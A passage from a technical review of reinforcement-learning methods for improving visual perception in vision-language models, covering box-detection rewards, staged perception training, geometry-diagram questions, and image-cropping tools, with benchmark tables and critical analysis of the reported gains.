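Researchers can also train the model on tasks where the answer is the reading of the image. If the task is to draw a box around the printed 10 or name the side it belongs to, a program can check the answer, and ordinary GRPO needs no extra terms. Another fix also leaves the algorithm unchanged but adds an action the model can use while reasoning to get an enlarged crop of the image.

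### Rewards for boxes and names

Visual-RFT, first published in 2025, trains models with GRPO to locate and classify objects. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes Visual-RFT's rewards and extends the method to search and coding tools.

In the detection task, the model returns boxes, each with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The program scores a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the correct box around the 10 is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 square pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

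The full reward is

R = average IoU + average confidence score + format reward

If the model gives a box a confidence of c, the box's confidence score is c when it matches an object and 1 − c when it matches nothing. If the model gives the box above a confidence of 0.9 and adds a false box with a confidence of 0.3, the average IoU is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 and the average confidence score is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. Without the false box, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.9.

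Because IoU is a graded score, a group of responses with imperfect boxes can still produce a learning signal, whereas a reward for exact answers would give them all zero. But the formula averages only over the boxes that the model draws, so the model loses no reward for leaving out an object. The confidence term also encourages the model to state extreme confidence. A box with a 60% chance of matching earns 0.4 + 0.2c on average, which is highest at c = 1. The quadratic reward that Che and colleagues used for factual answers would instead be highest on average at c = 0.6, the true chance of a match.

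For classification, the reward is 1 for the correct name and 0 otherwise, plus the format reward. With one example per class, this training raised accuracy at distinguishing similar categories, such as plant species, by 24.3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 4.3. With four examples per category, the detection score on COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose by 21.0 points. A 2-billion-parameter model's score on COCO categories that were new to it also rose, from 9.6 to 27.9. Part of that gain may come from learning to report boxes in the required format, but the model did not simply memorize the training categories.

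These results show that RLVR can teach a perception task from very little data, but not whether a model that draws better boxes also solves more geometry problems.

### Perception before visual reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested that kind of transfer with a separate stage of perception training. They started with about 15,000 photographs that had detailed captions. A language model turned each caption into a multiple-choice question about a small detail or a spatial relation, such as how many streetlamps a river reflects. The researchers kept a question only if a vision-language model got it wrong from the image but right from the caption.

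This filter finds questions that the model gets wrong because of perception errors, but it also tends to keep faulty questions. If a caption misdescribes the photograph, a model will give the stored answer when it reads the caption but not when it interprets the photograph correctly.

The researchers then ran GRPO in three stages: these perception questions, mathematics problems in text, and visual reasoning problems. They compared this with other orders, with a mixture of all the data, and with a version that replaced the perception stage with supervised fine-tuning on captions. Each score averages four benchmarks:

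| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perception | Qwen3-VL-8B, visual mathematics | Qwen3-VL-8B, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 76.3% | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| All data mixed | 40.7% | 76.0% | 49.6% | 79.7% |
| Perception, text, visual reasoning | 42.3% | 77.2% | 51.1% | 80.4% |
| Text, perception, visual reasoning | 42.9% | 76.3% | 50.7% | 80.9% |
| Visual reasoning, text, perception | 37.7% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 79.6% |
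| Captions (supervised), text, visual reasoning | 37.0% | 75.7% | 51.1% | 79.2% |

Reversing the order eliminated almost all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain in mathematics but reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's by only about a point. Perception training worked equally well as the second stage, so it does not have to come first. Both successful orders end with visual reasoning, the skill closest to the mathematics benchmarks. Training perception first and text last would show whether the early perception training or the final stage matters more.

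Reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised fine-tuning for the older model, but the two methods tied on mathematics for the newer one. The methods also used different training material, since the reinforcement learning version practised answering questions and the supervised version imitated captions.

Another doubt is that the paper describes the vision encoder as trainable in the staged runs but frozen in the mixed baseline, which would give staging an unfair advantage. An appendix largely resolves this. The baseline's published scores match those of a run with a trainable encoder, and Wu and colleagues also compared staged and mixed training with the encoder frozen in both or trainable in both. Staging scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.8 points averaged over six benchmarks.

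Adding the perception questions to the two reasoning stages had a modest effect, raising average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Ordering the data by difficulty helped about as much as ordering it by skill. On a different set of seven benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.6% after mixed training, 60.5% with the three stages, 60.4% when the mixed data went from easy to hard, and 63.0% with both kinds of order combined.

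### Basic questions about geometry diagrams

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPQA*, used a perception stage closer to the triangle problem, with questions about which vertex has the right angle, whether two lines are parallel, or whether a circle passes through a point. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the questions from descriptions of 5,420 diagrams, about half of them synthetic. After automatic filtering, people judged 92 of 100 sampled questions valid.

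Each diagram comes with about three questions, and a response earns the reward only if it answers all of them correctly. This makes guessing less effective, since random answers to three yes-or-no questions earn the reward 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single question.

After this stage, the model trained on ordinary geometry problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on new perception questions and on MathVista's geometry problems:

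| Training | Perception questions | Geometry problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.9% |
| Geometry problems only | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| Both kinds mixed | – | 65.9% |
| Perception, then geometry problems | 83.2% | 72.1% |

Training on geometry problems alone did not improve performance on geometry and lowered the perception score by 15 points, a much larger loss than other experiments found. *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with plain GRPO on a broader collection, and perception errors on We-Math fell by 7.6%. The narrow training set and the smaller model may both have contributed to the difference.

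The two-stage method's lead of 9.1 points over training on geometry problems alone is also less secure than it looks. The scores are consistent with a test of 208 problems, so the lead would be only 19 problems. The two-stage model also had an extra stage of training. At 7 billion parameters, the lead was 4.8 points, or ten problems. On the plane geometry problems in MathVerse, mixed training matched two-stage training on most versions of the problems. The two-stage model was clearly better only when the whole problem was in the image, scoring 45.5% against 39.8%.

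A higher perception score does not guarantee better problem solving. When the perception stage rewarded each question separately, the model did slightly better on the perception test than with an all-or-nothing reward. But it solved only 52.9% of the geometry problems, compared with 63.5% under the all-or-nothing reward and 63.9% before any training. Performance on these problems rose above its starting level only after the second stage.

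### Training on basic visual skills

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on tasks that are harder to put into words. They collected 1,400 examples similar to those in their benchmark and ran GRPO for 18 passes through the data. Overall accuracy rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

| Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing fine details | 12.7% | 19.4% |
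| Following lines and paths | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Understanding three-dimensional structure | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Recognizing visual patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% |

Accuracy rose most on choosing the piece that completes a flat pattern, from 23.3% to 45.0%. It fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting the two ends of a tangled line, and stayed at zero on a related task of observing lines.

Chen, Xie and colleagues suggest that RLVR mainly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with following a continuous line. A simpler explanation for the zero score may be that GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a model never succeeds. The overall decline for lines and paths is about one question. There is no blind training run for comparison, so better guesses about likely answers may explain some of the gains elsewhere.

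By contrast, similar training roughly doubled accuracy on the constructed coordinate scenes, which suggests that the choice of task matters more than whether it counts as "perception". In those scenes, the visual tokens already contained the coordinates, and the model could sometimes read them. Perhaps neither is true for tangled lines.

### Cropping while reasoning

Software often shrinks large photographs to limit the number of visual tokens. If it reduces a photograph from 8,000 pixels wide to 2,000, a sign 80 pixels wide shrinks to 20 pixels, narrower than the area covered by one of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens. Cropping the original photograph instead keeps the sign 80 pixels wide.

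Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to request such crops:

1. The model receives the image and the question and begins to reason.
2. It then either answers or writes the coordinates of a box.
3. If it writes coordinates, software cuts that region out of the original image and enlarges it. The vision encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, which join the end of the input.
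4. The model continues reasoning, with the original image, its own text and the crop all available. It can request up to six crops before it answers.

GRPO then updates the model on the text and coordinates it wrote, but not on the tokens of the returned crops. The reward combines a score for a correct answer, a score for format, and a bonus if the answer is correct and the model requested at least one crop. This training needs no labels showing where to look, although Zheng and colleagues used labelled regions beforehand to select search questions that a good crop could help answer.

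Without the bonus for cropping, the model soon stopped cropping and scored 55.4% on HR-Bench 8K, the version of HR-Bench with the largest images. It scored 71.8% when it got the bonus for every crop, even if its answer was wrong, and 72.6% when it got the bonus only for correct answers. But when the model answers correctly, it gets the same bonus for a crop of empty sky as for a crop that reveals the answer.

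### How much of the gain comes from the crop

Zheng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same questions without letting it crop:

| Test | Before training | Trained without crops | Trained with crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 71.2% | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.8% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 65.3% | 60.8% | 72.6% |

On V*, the model gained 17.3 of its 18.9 points without any crops. Only the largest images show a clear benefit from cropping.

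In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit when they turned cropping on and off in the finished model. With cropping, DeepEyes scored slightly lower on V* and only 1.4 points higher on HR-Bench 8K. Two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, gained at most 3.0 points on either test. All three called the cropping tool on more than 94% of questions. Zhao and colleagues also list DeepEyes at 85.6% on V* and its starting model at 78.5%, which would reduce the total gain from 18.9 points to about 7.

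To see whether the models used what the crops showed, they replaced the first crop that each model requested. The replacement was either a crop with the object in question or a random one without it. They then checked what the model wrote next:

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Reported an object that was not there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
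| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |

DeepEyes almost always reported the object, whatever the crop contained. It may have already recognized the object in the full image, which would explain how its answers could still be correct. CodeV missed objects that were in the crop, although its training rewarded it for cropping the right region, because choosing a region and reading what it contains are separate skills.

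Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training and found that false reports became more common. At the start, the model reported seeing an object in 51.7% of the crops that did not contain it, and by the end it did so in all of them. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without any crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Training therefore improved how well the model read the original image, while its answers came to depend less on the crops.

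Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) attributes most of the gains from tool-use training to improvement in the model itself. Training made the tool less likely to spoil a correct answer but did not reliably help with problems the model could not solve alone. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four families of tasks and found little evidence that tools consistently enlarged the set of problems the agents could solve.

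### Making the crop necessary

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model learns to ignore image crops because it can answer many training questions without them. Their method, FaithTwI, estimates the current model's accuracy on each question with and without the correct crop, then trains the model only on questions where the crop helps. It repeats this selection as the model improves. Another reward encourages the model to answer without a crop when it can do so reliably.

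FaithTwI, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with crops and 71.5% without them. A separate model, trained on the same kind of data but never allowed to crop, scored 70.6%. Crops can therefore add about six points on very large images when training makes them necessary. FaithTwI also wrongly reported only 8.7% of present objects as absent and only 2.2% of absent objects as present.

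However, the low rate of false reports came mostly from a few demonstrations of how to recover from a crop that missed its target, and owed little to the careful choice of questions. The demonstrations were among 1,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning, false reports rose to 96.3%, even with the selected questions. When they kept it but dropped both the question selection and the extra reward, false reports were only 7.4%.

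### What happens to reasoning

DeepEyes improved at mathematics even though it spent training time on crops, gaining 1.8 points on MathVista, 1.7 on MathVerse and 4.3 on We-Math. Early projects that trained only on reasoning problems gained about three times as much on MathVista, so cropping is not an efficient way to improve mathematical performance.

DeepEyes' training data included reasoning problems, which may have protected its reasoning ability. When Zheng and colleagues raised the share of these problems from 23% to 42%, the MathVerse score rose by another 4.5 points and the V* score rose from 90.1% to 91.6%. As with the mixtures of coordinate scenes and ordinary questions, perception and reasoning can improve together if training includes both.

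GeoPQA had more mixed side effects. Compared with training on geometry problems alone, adding the perception stage raised the model's MathVista score on algebra by 6.8 points but lowered its scores on numerical common sense by 2.8 points and on word problems by 1.1.

### Which errors these repairs can reach, and what they cost

Training on perception tasks with checkable answers is best suited to details that the visual tokens contain but the language model fails to use. Wu and colleagues' staged training worked about as well with a frozen encoder, which suggests most of its benefit came from better use of existing tokens. Details missing from the tokens also require changes to the encoder.

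A crop can supply detail that the first encoding lost because the image was too small. But it passes through the same encoder, so it can't help if that encoder fails to represent the pattern at any size. In the Turing Eye Test, shrinking the hidden words made them readable, so zooming in would probably make them harder to read. A crop can also remove the context that a detail needs. If it enlarges the label 10 but leaves out the corners of the triangle, the model can easily read the number but still can't determine whether it belongs to AB or BC.

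Some image questions require facts that the model never stored, and neither perception training nor cropping supplies them. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore trained models to search the web. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.7 percentage points in exact answers on their own test of image questions that require a search.

The costs of training are moderate by the standards of the field. The numbers of responses below follow from the published settings:

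| Training run | Training material | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|
| GeoPQA, perception stage | 5,420 diagrams with 16,341 questions | about 271,000 |
| BabyVision | 1,400 examples | about 252,000 |
| DeepEyes | filtered search, chart and reasoning questions | about 328,000 |
| FaithTwI | 13,000 questions and 1,000 demonstrations | about 184,000 |

The BabyVision run took about three days on eight H800 processors. In Wu and colleagues' training, the perception stage took only 90 of 930 steps, so it added little to the compute needed for training on reasoning.

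Getting good labels is often the harder part. Visual-RFT needs correct boxes, and FaithTwI needs the location of the evidence for every question, which it got from a separate object-finding model. Cropping also adds computation after training, every time the model takes another look. For Qwen2.5-VL, each crop of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels adds about 1,300 visual tokens to the input.
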